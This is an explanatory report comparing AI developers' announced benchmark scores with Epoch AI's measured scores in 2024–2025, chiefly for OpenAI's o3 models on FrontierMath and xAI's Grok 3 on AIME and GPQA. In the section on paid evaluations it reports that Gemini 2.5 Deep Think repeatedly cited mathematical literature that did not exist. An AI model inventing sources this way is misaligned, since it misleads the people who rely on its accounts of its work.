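# Epoch AI's measured benchmark scores and the scores AI developers announced, 2024–2025

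## How benchmark scores are made, and Epoch AI's part in testing them

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. AI developers publish these scores when they announce a new model. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation that collects data on trends in AI, runs some of the same tests itself and posts the results in a public database, the Benchmarking Hub. This report calls a result that a developer publishes for its own model an *announced score* and a result that Epoch obtained by running the benchmark itself a *measured score*. The two can differ considerably for the same model and benchmark without any cheating, because a score depends on many choices that the benchmark's name doesn't specify.

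### The choices behind a number

GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, is about as simple as benchmarks get. The tester gives the model an instruction (the prompt) and a question with four options, then marks the letter it chooses. But according to a post in Epoch AI's newsletter, four popular programs for running the test all used different set-ups, varying the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. When Epoch's staff tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though chance alone could explain that spread with so few questions.

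Marking rules can lower scores more, at least for weak models. Epoch's program gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the answer is in a set format. Under that rule, the older model Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15%, ten points below the 25% expected from random guessing.

The tester also has to choose which version of a model to run, since one name often covers several levels of reasoning effort. Higher effort means more test-time compute, the computing used while a model answers rather than while it is trained. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives a model prompts, tools and limits during a test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Epoch's newsletter reports that changing the scaffold alone made a difference of up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. The set of problems can also vary. OpenAI ran only 477 of that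 benchmark's 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with the test infrastructure.

The meaning of a benchmark score depends on how many attempts the model gets. *Pass@1* is the share of problems a model solves when one attempt per problem counts. Averaging several runs of the whole benchmark also estimates pass@1, but with less random variation. *Cons@64*, short for "consensus", is the score when a model answers each problem 64 times and its most frequent answer counts, so that occasional errors drop out. A more generous rule gives credit if any attempt succeeds. On Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, for example, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 hard mathematics problems (13%) in each of two runs, but not the same six, so it solved eight (17%) in at least one run.

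Finally, scores vary by chance, and the standard error measures how much they would be expected to vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for questions marked simply right or wrong: $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and about 10 points on a single paper of the AIME, a 15-problem US school mathematics competition that is also used as an AI test. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the score, so one AIME paper is weak evidence of which of two good models is better.

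Repeating a test reduces the part of the error that comes from chance variation in the model's answers to each question. The rest of the error comes from which questions happened to be included in the test, and repeats don't reduce it. Miller works through a case in which the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Two answers per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. By the same formula, sixteen answers cut it by 62.5%.

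### The Benchmarking Hub

Epoch AI (2024) opened the Hub on 27 November 2024 with two tests, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5, which is the hardest part of a collection of school competition problems. Epoch said it started the project because the AI community often relied on developers' claims about their own models. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond.

At first the Hub offered scores and charts. Epoch AI's *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025) describes an overhaul on 7 February 2025 that added the evidence behind them. Epoch moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source library from the UK government, and began to publish logs that show the prompt, the model's response and the mark for every question. It also published its test code, though this might differ slightly from the code it had run. Outsiders can therefore check a measured score question by question,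 with two exceptions that Epoch AI notes. Copyright discussions have kept the MATH Level 5 logs offline. For FrontierMath, Epoch's own mathematics benchmark and the one outsiders would most like to check, the logs cover only ten public sample problems, since logs for the rest would give the problems away.

The Hub combines scores Epoch measured with scores from other sources. Epoch itself runs GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and a set of mock AIME papers, and it has since added others, including a test of chess puzzles. For many more benchmarks it collects outside results, preferably from the maintainers' official leaderboards. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists Aider Polyglot, a coding test, and the ARC-AGI puzzles in this group. Epoch says it has much less insight into how those scores were produced.

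Epoch runs its own question-and-answer tests the same way for every model. It leaves the temperature at the developer's default, adds no background instructions, and asks the model to reason step by step without showing it worked examples. Uniform settings make models comparable, but they may not capture a particular model's best performance, which a developer presenting a product will want to show. In October 2024 Anthropic announced a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch believed that differences in settings caused it but could not tell which ones, because reports of scores often omit the prompt and temperature.

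The error bars on the Hub's main chart extend one standard error each way, so they are about half as wide as a 95% confidence interval.

### FrontierMath

Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of new, unpublished problems written by professional mathematicians, hard enough that models at the time solved almost none. By mid-2025 it had 350 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3, with 300 problems, as ranging from undergraduate mathematics to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4, with 50, as research-level. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch has made twelve problems public and reports scores on the rest.

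Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number or an exact symbolic expression, so a program can mark it. The model submits a short Python function that returns the answer, and it gets one point or none. Nobody marks the reasoning, which keeps the test inexpensive and objective but lets a model earn the point without a proof. In Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, Google's model sometimes solved a variant of one public sample problem by computing small cases and guessing the formula from the pattern. Epoch designs the actual test problems to resist this kind of guessing.

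The test is a conversation between the model and a scaffold. The model may think at length and run Python code for up to 30 seconds per run, and it submits a single final answer. The whole exchange has a cap on tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which also records a June 2026 correction of errors in 42% of the problems, sets the cap at 1,000,000 tokens and requires the model to answer once it reaches 660,000. According to the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch raised the cap tenfold on 13 November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it. Its earlier measured scores therefore come from runs with about 100,000 tokens per problem. OpenAI used a different method for its own FrontierMath tests, and Epoch had no part in them.

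### OpenAI's stake in FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for Epoch's work on FrontierMath, but the public did not learn this until 20 December 2024, more than a month after the benchmark's launch. That same day, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, Epoch disclosed the link in a footnote to a revised version of its paper, thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The footnote left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

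Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave those facts in January 2025. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems. Withholding the solutions to this holdout set would allow a fair test of OpenAI's models, but Epoch was still finalising the set. Epoch was free to test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It had also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the November launch and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

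Epoch AI has said that the contract allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, but that many of them never heard this. In *What is Epoch?*, an essay from June 2025, its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch AI had told only the contributors who explicitly asked.

Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of claims about human-level AI, who applied both adjectives to the way OpenAI had presented o3. Marcus wanted OpenAI to reveal how far it had trained on the material "directly or indirectly". Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised for the secrecy and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the problems in training. Outsiders had no way to check this. A ban on training, read narrowly, also leaves a developer free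 to use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model it is building.

Besiroglu also pointed to a holdout set that OpenAI had not seen and that "enables us to independently verify model capabilities". That claim was premature because the set was not finished. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's o3 figure was accurate but wrote that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on "the holdout set we are developing".

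The finished arrangement is close to the plan. OpenAI has the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, which leaves 53 held out, and it has 30 of the 50 problems in Tier 4 along with their solutions. A model that had benefited from the solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model from 2026. In Tiers 1 to 3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out ones. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro but is no evidence about o3. With only 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1 to 3, the standard error of the difference there is between 7 and 8 points, so the comparison could easily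 miss a modest advantage.

Sevilla acknowledged in the June 2025 essay that OpenAI being the only AI company with access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". For future benchmarks, Epoch promised to keep ownership, give AI companies equal access, and tell contributors about the funding without being asked.

### Paid work for other developers

Epoch gets most of its money from grants and donations, but developers other than OpenAI have also paid it. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists commissioned work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and a 2026 audit of FrontierMath for OpenAI. Epoch also holds some AI and semiconductor stocks. It says that when it decides whom to work with, it looks for full editorial independence over anything it will publish.

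Epoch AI's paid work in 2025 included evaluations of two new models, xAI's Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Both reports name the company that commissioned them, state that Epoch kept editorial control, and invite other developers to order the same service. A firm that sells evaluations to the companies it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but neither report appears to have been softened for that reason. The Deep Think report credits the model with a record on FrontierMath, but also says it repeatedly cited mathematical literature that did not exist or did not contain the stated results. *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* calls some of the charts in xAI's launch post misleading, partly because they included AIME results obtained with a Python tool, although the competition's problems are meant to be solved by hand. It adds that this does not undermine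 the overall conclusion about the model. xAI also paid for Grok 4's FrontierMath test, without a non-disclosure agreement, and Epoch published a Tier 4 score of 2%, noting that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems.

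## OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and measured a score of about 10%. The gap was wider for o3-mini, for which OpenAI announced 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. The two gaps need partly different explanations, because OpenAI changed o3 between announcement and release but announced o3-mini's score on the day it released that model.

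### The announced and measured scores

OpenAI's chart of 20 December 2024 had two bars for o3, one at 25% and the other below 10%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, told viewers that o3 reached the higher score in "aggressive test-time compute settings", which means it used an unusual amount of computing, as Dataconomy reports.

When OpenAI announced o3-mini on 31 January 2025, it reported that the model, at high reasoning effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including over 28% of those in Tier 3, then the hardest tier (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI called these numbers provisional. The chart beside them showed much lower results without tools, at 10% or less with one attempt per problem. With eight attempts the score was 20%, according to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a March 2025 essay by a former medallist at the International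 Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

Epoch had published its measured score for o3-mini at high effort by March. Its score for o3 followed on 18 April (Crouse 2025, *OpenAI's o3*), two days after OpenAI released the model. In August OpenAI published another score for the released o3, in a table comparing it with the new GPT-5.

| Date | Model | Tester | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3, unreleased version | OpenAI | heavy test-time compute | 25% |
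| December 2024 | o3, unreleased version | OpenAI | lower bar on the chart | below 10% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python, one attempt | over 32% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | no tools, one attempt | 10% or less |
| March 2025 | o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | Python, one attempt | 11% |
| April 2025 | o3, released version | Epoch AI | Python, one attempt | about 10% |
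| August 2025 | o3 (high), released version | OpenAI | Python | 15.8% |

For both models, Epoch's result is close to the lower of the two scores OpenAI had announced, as Epoch itself noted for o3. The higher scores need explaining.

### Chance and the choice of problems

Chance is easy to rule out as the explanation for the gaps between the announced and measured scores. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch's tests used 290. With sets of those sizes, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points for o3's announced score and 1.8 for its measured score. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.7 points, and the 15-point gap is about four times that. For o3-mini, the standard error of the difference is 3.9 points, and the 21-point gap is more than five times as large. This calculation treats the two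 sets as separate samples. If they share problems, as they very likely do, the true standard errors of the differences are smaller, and chance is even less likely to explain the gaps.

The choice of problems could matter more, because the 110 or so problems that Epoch added may have been much harder than the first 180. But if the 290 include all of the 180, this can explain only part of the difference. Solving 32% of 180 problems means solving 58, and a model that solved those 58 and failed every other problem would still score 20% on the 290, well above the 11% that Epoch measured.

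Epoch's description of the two sets does not confirm that the larger includes the smaller, but the argument holds even if some of the smaller set's problems are missing from the larger. A score of 11% on 290 problems is 32 correct answers, so missing problems could explain the lower score only if Epoch's set lacked at least 26 of the 58 solved problems. Epoch left its ten public sample problems out of the 290, which could account for ten of the 26. Between November and February, it would also have had to drop at least 16 others, all of which o3-mini had solved.

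The limit is looser for o3. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers, which would be 16% of 290. The choice of problems could therefore account for up to nine of the 15 points, but only if o3 failed every added problem. That seems unlikely given OpenAI's results for o3-mini, which did almost as well on the harder Tier 3 problems as on the whole set.

When Epoch ran o3-mini at medium effort, the model had a much higher success rate on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI used a different effort setting, so the comparison with its results is imperfect, but it suggests that OpenAI's set-up helped most on the hard problems, as one would expect if the model had much longer to think.

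### More computing and a stronger scaffold

Epoch also suggested that OpenAI may have used more test-time compute or a better scaffold, but said it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Access to Python cannot explain the whole difference, since Epoch's scaffold also lets models run Python. With Python access, o3-mini scored about the same in Epoch's test as it had without tools in OpenAI's.

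Epoch's Elliot Glazer, who had the written reasoning from o3-mini's high-scoring run, gave direct evidence about the computing involved in a reply to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. He described extremely long reasoning in which the model disputed its own claims, caught many of its own errors and inventions, and backtracked until it found an approach it was confident in. Glazer was fairly sure that no member of the public could get this performance out of o3-mini. But he did not know exactly what the higher scores represented, and thought tools, scaffolding or a majority vote over several answers might also have contributed.

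A model that needed to reason at such length would have reached Epoch's limit at the time, about 100,000 tokens per problem. OpenAI (2025) likewise reported in its release post for o3 that the model's performance kept improving when it had longer to think.

In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (August 2025), the released o3 scores 15.8% at high effort with Python as its only tool. OpenAI also ran the December test, so differences between its methods and Epoch's can't explain the roughly nine points between those two results. The comparison is not exact, because the post doesn't state which problems OpenAI used. The other six points of the 15-point gap, from 15.8% to Epoch's 10%, are roughly two standard errors whichever of the two problem sets OpenAI used. That is borderline for chance, and a modest difference in scaffold or token limit could easily produce it.

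In the same table, GPT-5, a much stronger model released six months after o3-mini, scores 26.3%, and the newer small model o4-mini scores 15.4%. Under the same conditions, o3-mini would probably not have beaten both, so its January score of 32% must depend heavily on how OpenAI ran the test or which problems it used.

### A different model

The o3 that OpenAI released also differed from the one it had announced. OpenAI confirmed this to ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles called ARC-AGI. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the released model could take images as input, had extra training for chat and product use, and offered less test-time compute than the December version. Dataconomy reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described the released model as better optimised for real-world use and speed.

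ARC Prize had tested the December version of o3, which scored 76% on the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles with a compute limit and 88% without one. The released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks, too few for a fair score because it tended to finish the easier tasks first.

This comparison exaggerates the decline, partly because the released model has no score at its highest effort. OpenAI also told ARC Prize that it had trained the December version on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset but had not directly trained the released version on the puzzles. That training could account for much of the December result without making the model better at anything else.

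OpenAI's own scores for o3 changed little on other tests. Its GPQA Diamond score went from 87.7% in the December presentation, as Willison (2024) recorded in *Live blog*, to 83.3% in OpenAI's August table. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, went from 71.7% to 69.1%. Both declines are small enough to be due to chance, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain well why the FrontierMath score fell by more than half. The lower limit on computing explains it better, because long reasoning should matter most on the hardest problems. If so, "a different model" and "less computing" are largely the same explanation.

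A change of model does not explain the gap between the o3-mini scores, unless OpenAI had also tested an unreleased version of that model. One commenter on the March essay assumed it had, but OpenAI presented the 32% in its announcement as a result for the model it was releasing.

### Access to the solutions

Critics suspected a less innocent cause: that OpenAI had trained its models on the solutions it held, despite its verbal promise not to.

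Training on the solutions would be a poor explanation for these gaps, because a model that had memorised the answers could also have given them in Epoch's tests, with very little reasoning. Epoch's low scores are evidence that the released o3 and o3-mini had not memorised much of the benchmark. They are weaker evidence about the unreleased December version of o3, which Epoch never tested.

Access to the answers could also have let OpenAI try many prompts, scaffolds and settings on the same problems and announce the best result. This would raise the announced score without changing the one Epoch AI measured. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath commented on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* that OpenAI was probably improving its models against the benchmark, at least indirectly. The published scores do not rule this out.

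Epoch could later check for an effect of access on Tier 4, where OpenAI had the solutions to 28 of the 48 problems used for scoring. Epoch reported that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, five of them among the 20 held out. The model therefore solved a larger share of the held-out problems (25%) than of those OpenAI had (11%), the opposite of what cheating would produce.

The result has little bearing on o3 because it concerns a later model and problems that were not yet part of the benchmark when OpenAI announced the 25% score. The samples are also small, so the standard error of the 14-point difference is about 11 points. Comparing o3's results on the held-out and shared problems in Tiers 1 to 3 would be more direct. But at a success rate of 10%, o3 would solve only about five of the 53 held-out problems on average, and a difference of two either way would not be meaningful.

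### How people read the 25%

Even people who knew the benchmark well overestimated what the December score meant. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that its writer was "really freaked out" by the score and asked Glazer for his opinion the next day. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO", a contest in which the world's best school students write full proofs.

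OpenAI then released o3-mini, with an announced score even higher than o3's. As far as the author knew, o3-mini could not solve any recent IMO problem. It did about as well as Hungary's best eighth-grader on problems from a Hungarian school competition. The author tested the ordinary chat version, without OpenAI's long reasoning runs, and conceded after Glazer's reply that those runs might have made more difference than assumed in the essay.

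The essay's main explanation, though, was that FrontierMath problems are graded only on their final answers. The author had helped choose problems for competitions with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to come up with ones that needed creative ideas. A model could therefore do well through knowledge and careful calculation and still be poor at proofs. On this view, the 25% score would have been misleading about o3's mathematical ability even if every user could have reproduced it.

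Epoch AI had measured a released model above that level by October 2025, when it reported 29% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Its staff ran that test by hand in the Gemini app, where the model could search the web, so the conditions differed from the o3 test. GPT-5 may have reached 25% a little earlier. AI World's *GPT-5 leads in key math reasoning benchmarks* (2025) shows that Epoch had tested it by 9 August. It therefore took eight to ten months for a released model to match the December announcement in Epoch's tests.

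### The 2026 correction

All of these scores come from a version of FrontierMath that contained many mistakes. An early sign was the first public sample problem, which the March 2025 essay found to be nonsense as stated. The error took five minutes to spot, yet apparently nobody had reported it in the four months the problem had been online. The mathematician who wrote the problem agreed that a formula was wrong, but thought that models had understood its intended meaning.

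In May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2 followed on 12 June, after people had checked the flags. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five, and it corrected 12 in Tier 4 and removed seven. These changes affected 147 of 350 problems, or 42%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, and quotes Epoch's statement that it had retested "a selection of notable models".

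Because of the errors, both of o3's scores probably understated how many problems of this kind it could solve. If a model could never get credit on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on Tiers 1 to 3 was about 57%. In that case, o3's measured 10% corresponds to 17% of the sound problems and the announced 25% corresponds to 44%, so the gap between them remains.

Epoch appears to have retested both models. Epoch AI's results pages *o3* and *o3-mini* show 33% and 19%, respectively, in the same row of the mathematics section. That row is almost certainly Tiers 1 to 3 of version 2, because it comes directly above Tier 4 of version 2 in Epoch AI's *GPT-5*.

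If so, the two models' results changed differently. The rough calculation above predicts 19% for o3-mini, which is the score Epoch now reports. For o3 it predicts 17%, and the new score is nearly twice that. The corrections alone don't easily explain such a rise, but version 2 also allows a million tokens per problem, ten times as many as in early 2025. In the old tests o3 did no better than o3-mini, but it is now 14 points ahead, a gap of almost four standard errors. The most likely reason is that the old token limit held o3 back, which would fit Glazer's account of what long reasoning could do.

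The 33% suggests that Epoch's 10% was a low estimate of what the released o3 could do with more time. It does not confirm the 25%, which OpenAI obtained with a different version of the model on the uncorrected problems.

Newer models have since far exceeded these scores. On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5 scores 22%, and the best result on the Benchmarking Hub is now 100%.

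## xAI's Grok 3: the disputed chart and later independent tests

In February 2025, OpenAI employees accused xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of using a misleading chart to make its new model Grok 3 look better than OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI, which had no part in the dispute, measured Grok 3 after xAI opened the model to developers in April. Its measurements don't include the mathematics test that the dispute was about.

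### xAI's claims

Grok 3 came in full-size and mini versions. Both could either answer immediately or use a mode xAI called Think to reason at length first. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), a post dated 19 February, reports that Grok 3 (Think) scored 93.3% on AIME 2025 at cons@64, a vote among 64 answers per problem. The post also reports that it scored 84.6% on GPQA Diamond. With reasoning turned off, according to the post, Grok 3 scored 75.4% on GPQA and the mini version scored 66.2%. Both models were still in training, and xAI planned frequent updates over the next few months.

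The 84.6% is probably not a first-attempt score, though a reader could take it for one because the post mentions cons@64 only for the AIME result. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, xAI's GPQA scores for the two reasoning models (85% and 84%, rounded) also relied on a large but unspecified amount of extra computing.

AIME 2025 combines two exams, which students took on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language models that uses the contest as a test. Each problem is worth 6.7 percentage points on a single 15-problem exam and 3.3 points on the two combined. A combined score of 93.3% means 28 correct answers out of 30.

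Using such a recent contest was a point in xAI's favour. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, adjusting for how hard human contestants found each one. Many models did 10 to 20% better on the 2024 problems than expected, presumably because those problems were in their training data. The team also found that eight of the 30 problems in the 2025 contest had already appeared online in similar form, but these were mostly easy and made little difference to the results.

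### The objection and the replies

xAI's chart showed its own models at cons@64 but gave o3-mini at high effort only at pass@1, its single-attempt score. The AI newsletter Data Phoenix gives the numbers:

| Model | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not shown |
| Grok 3 mini (Think) | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 77.3% | 93.3% |

On first attempts, o3-mini scored higher than Grok 3 mini, which scored higher than the full-size Grok 3. With the vote, the full-size Grok 3 scored higher than the mini version, and both exceeded o3-mini's first-attempt score. A vote would probably have raised o3-mini's score too, but the chart didn't show that result.

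The 86.6% came from MathArena, a public leaderboard run by Balunovic and colleagues. They ask each model every question four times and average the results, with no voting. xAI published its own first-attempt scores, so it hadn't hidden anything from a careful reader, but the tallest bars in its chart could lead readers to compare different quantities.

LatestLY (2025) reproduces the exchange that followed on X. Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, wrote that the Grok team had incentives "to cheat and deceive in evals" and that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 in every evaluation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied, "Completely wrong. We just used the same method you guys used."

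Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published charts mixing the two rules. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI was comparing its own models. It wanted to show that the new o3-mini (high) could beat the older o1 with a single attempt, even when o1 had the benefit of a vote. The vote helped the losing model in OpenAI's chart, whereas in xAI's it helped the product xAI was selling against a competitor's model. OpenAI's two-bar chart for o3 on FrontierMath would have been a closer precedent.

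Power's "every eval" was also an overstatement, at least if "Grok 3" includes the mini version. *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini (high) on GPQA, the 2024 AIME and LiveCodeBench, a programming test, in its usual mode, without the extra computing. Those are xAI's own numbers, however, and the 2024 AIME is the contest with the contamination problem.

The first-attempt scores also don't settle which model was better at mathematics. o3-mini's nine-point lead over Grok 3 amounts to about three problems, and its lead over the Grok mini amounts to between one and two. With 30 problems, the standard error is about 6 points for o3-mini's score and 8 for Grok 3's. Because all the models answered the same problems, the comparison is somewhat more precise than those errors suggest, but it is still weak evidence about mathematics in general.

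Nathan Lambert had raised a different problem the day after the launch, before Power and Babuschkin argued. In *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he asked what the shaded parts of the bars meant and noted that outsiders didn't know how much computing each model had used for its score. The number of attempts doesn't show this, because a model set to high effort may write one very long answer where another writes several short ones. For this reason, an X user posting as Teortaxes thought o3-mini's "pass@1" score deserved more scrutiny than Grok's.

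In April 2025, xAI set the price of a million output tokens at $15 for Grok 3 and $0.50 for Grok 3 Mini, according to AIN's *Elon Musk's xAI makes its flagship Grok 3 model available via API* (2025). At those rates, 64 answers from Grok 3 Mini cost about as much as two answers of the same length from Grok 3.

### How a vote changes a score

Suppose a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts, gives its most common wrong answer in 15%, and spreads the remaining 45% over many other wrong answers. Its expected pass@1 on this problem is 40%. Over 64 attempts, the right answer will get about 26 votes on average and the most common wrong answer about 10.

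If $p$ is the chance that an attempt gives the right answer, $q$ the chance that it gives the most common wrong answer, and $n$ the number of attempts, the right answer leads by an average of $n(p-q)$ votes, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n\,[\,p+q-(p-q)^2\,]}$. Here the average lead is 16 votes and the standard deviation is 5.6. The lead would have to fall almost three standard deviations below its average to disappear, so the right answer wins the vote about 99.7% of the time, compared with 40% for a single attempt.

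Suppose instead that the model gives the same wrong answer in 45% of its attempts. It is still right 40% of the time, so pass@1 hasn't changed. But the right answer is now 3 votes behind on average, with a standard deviation of 7.4. It loses the vote about 64% of the time, wins about 31% and ties in the rest. With many more attempts, it would almost always lose.

Taking the most common of 64 answers helps a model whose mistakes are scattered, but not one that keeps making the same mistake. Grok 3 (Think) solved about 23 of the 30 AIME problems (77.3%) on an average attempt and 28 by vote. It must have gotten many problems wrong some of the time while still giving the right answer more often than any single wrong one. That ability is useful to someone willing to pay for 64 answers, but the single-attempt score is a better guide for a person asking once.

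Voting also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 999 on the AIME, so it can't be used on 64 differently worded proofs.

### Access to Grok 3 (Think)

To check xAI's claims on a large scale, outsiders needed an API, which lets their own programs send questions to a model. Epoch AI usually runs GPQA Diamond 16 times, which requires 3,168 answers, a lot to collect by hand in a chat window. Chat products can also behave differently from the bare model. When Epoch AI later studied Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's next model that had no API, the chat version tended to search the web and often found write-ups of the problems it was supposed to solve on its own.

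In its February post, xAI promised API access to "both the standard and reasoning models" within weeks. The API opened in April, but it offered reasoning only for the mini model. Apidog's *Reasoning*, a copy of xAI's developer guide from 10 April, states that the full-size Grok 3 models "do not support reasoning". Oracle resells the model through its cloud service, and Oracle's *xAI Grok 3* also lists "No" under reasoning. The testing firm Artificial Analysis lists the February reasoning model in *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta* but marks it "Not available" from any provider.

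The public could use Grok 3 (Think) by pressing a button in xAI's chat product, but xAI apparently never offered the model through its public API. The GPQA score of 84.6% and both AIME scores for the full-size model come only from xAI.

In *Proof or Bluff?*, an outside team (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) gave Grok 3 and ten other models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The AIME is a qualifying round for the olympiad, which requires full proofs. Each model tried every problem four times, and two expert judges marked each answer out of seven points.

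"Grok 3 Beta (Think)" averaged 2.0 points out of 42, all on the first problem. One of its four attempts at that problem earned full marks, so the other three earned only about one point in total. o3-mini (high) averaged 0.9, but the test was too small to show which of the two was better. The best model, a May version of the Chinese DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6. The paper refers to default settings from official APIs but lists no cost for Grok 3, which is how it treats free models. The team may have used the chat product or had private access.

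These low marks don't contradict xAI's AIME scores, since o3-mini did no better on proofs and MathArena had measured its 86.6% independently.

### Epoch's measurements

Epoch AI's *Grok-3 mini* lists a GPQA Diamond score of 76% for that model. The next column lists 68% for an xAI model identified only by its release date, 9 April 2025. This is the full-size Grok 3, since Epoch AI's *Grok 3* lists the same date and benchmark scores. The API version of Grok 3 could not reason, so the 68% should be compared with xAI's score with reasoning off.

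| Model and mode | Announced GPQA score, February 2025 | Epoch's measured score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, reasoning off | 75.4% | 68% |
| Grok 3 (Think) | 84.6%, with extra computing | none |
| Grok 3 mini, reasoning on | about 84%, with extra computing | 76% |

Anyone who set the 68% against the 84.6% would find a gap of 17 points, more than twice the true one of 7.

A seven-point gap is still large, and chance is unlikely to explain it, since Epoch AI puts the standard errors of its GPQA Diamond scores at around 2 to 3 points. Differences in settings, such as the prompt, are a more likely cause, as Epoch suspected for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. xAI tested an unfinished model in February and Epoch tested the April release, but two more months of training would normally raise a score.

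xAI's table used Anthropic's announced 65% for Claude, which put Grok 3 ten points ahead. In Epoch's tests Grok 3 leads by 13. The comparison xAI drew between the two models therefore holds up, even though both announced scores are higher than Epoch's. Grok 3 also improved greatly on an xAI model from December 2024, which Epoch measured at 54%.

The eight-point gap for Grok 3 mini is partly due to different scoring rules. The announced 84% involved extra computing, while Epoch averages single attempts. xAI's first-attempt score must have been lower than 84%, but not below about 80%, because *Grok 3 Scales Up* reports that the model beat o3-mini's 80% in its usual mode. Under the same scoring rule, the gap is therefore between 4 and 8 points, and chance could explain a gap near 4.

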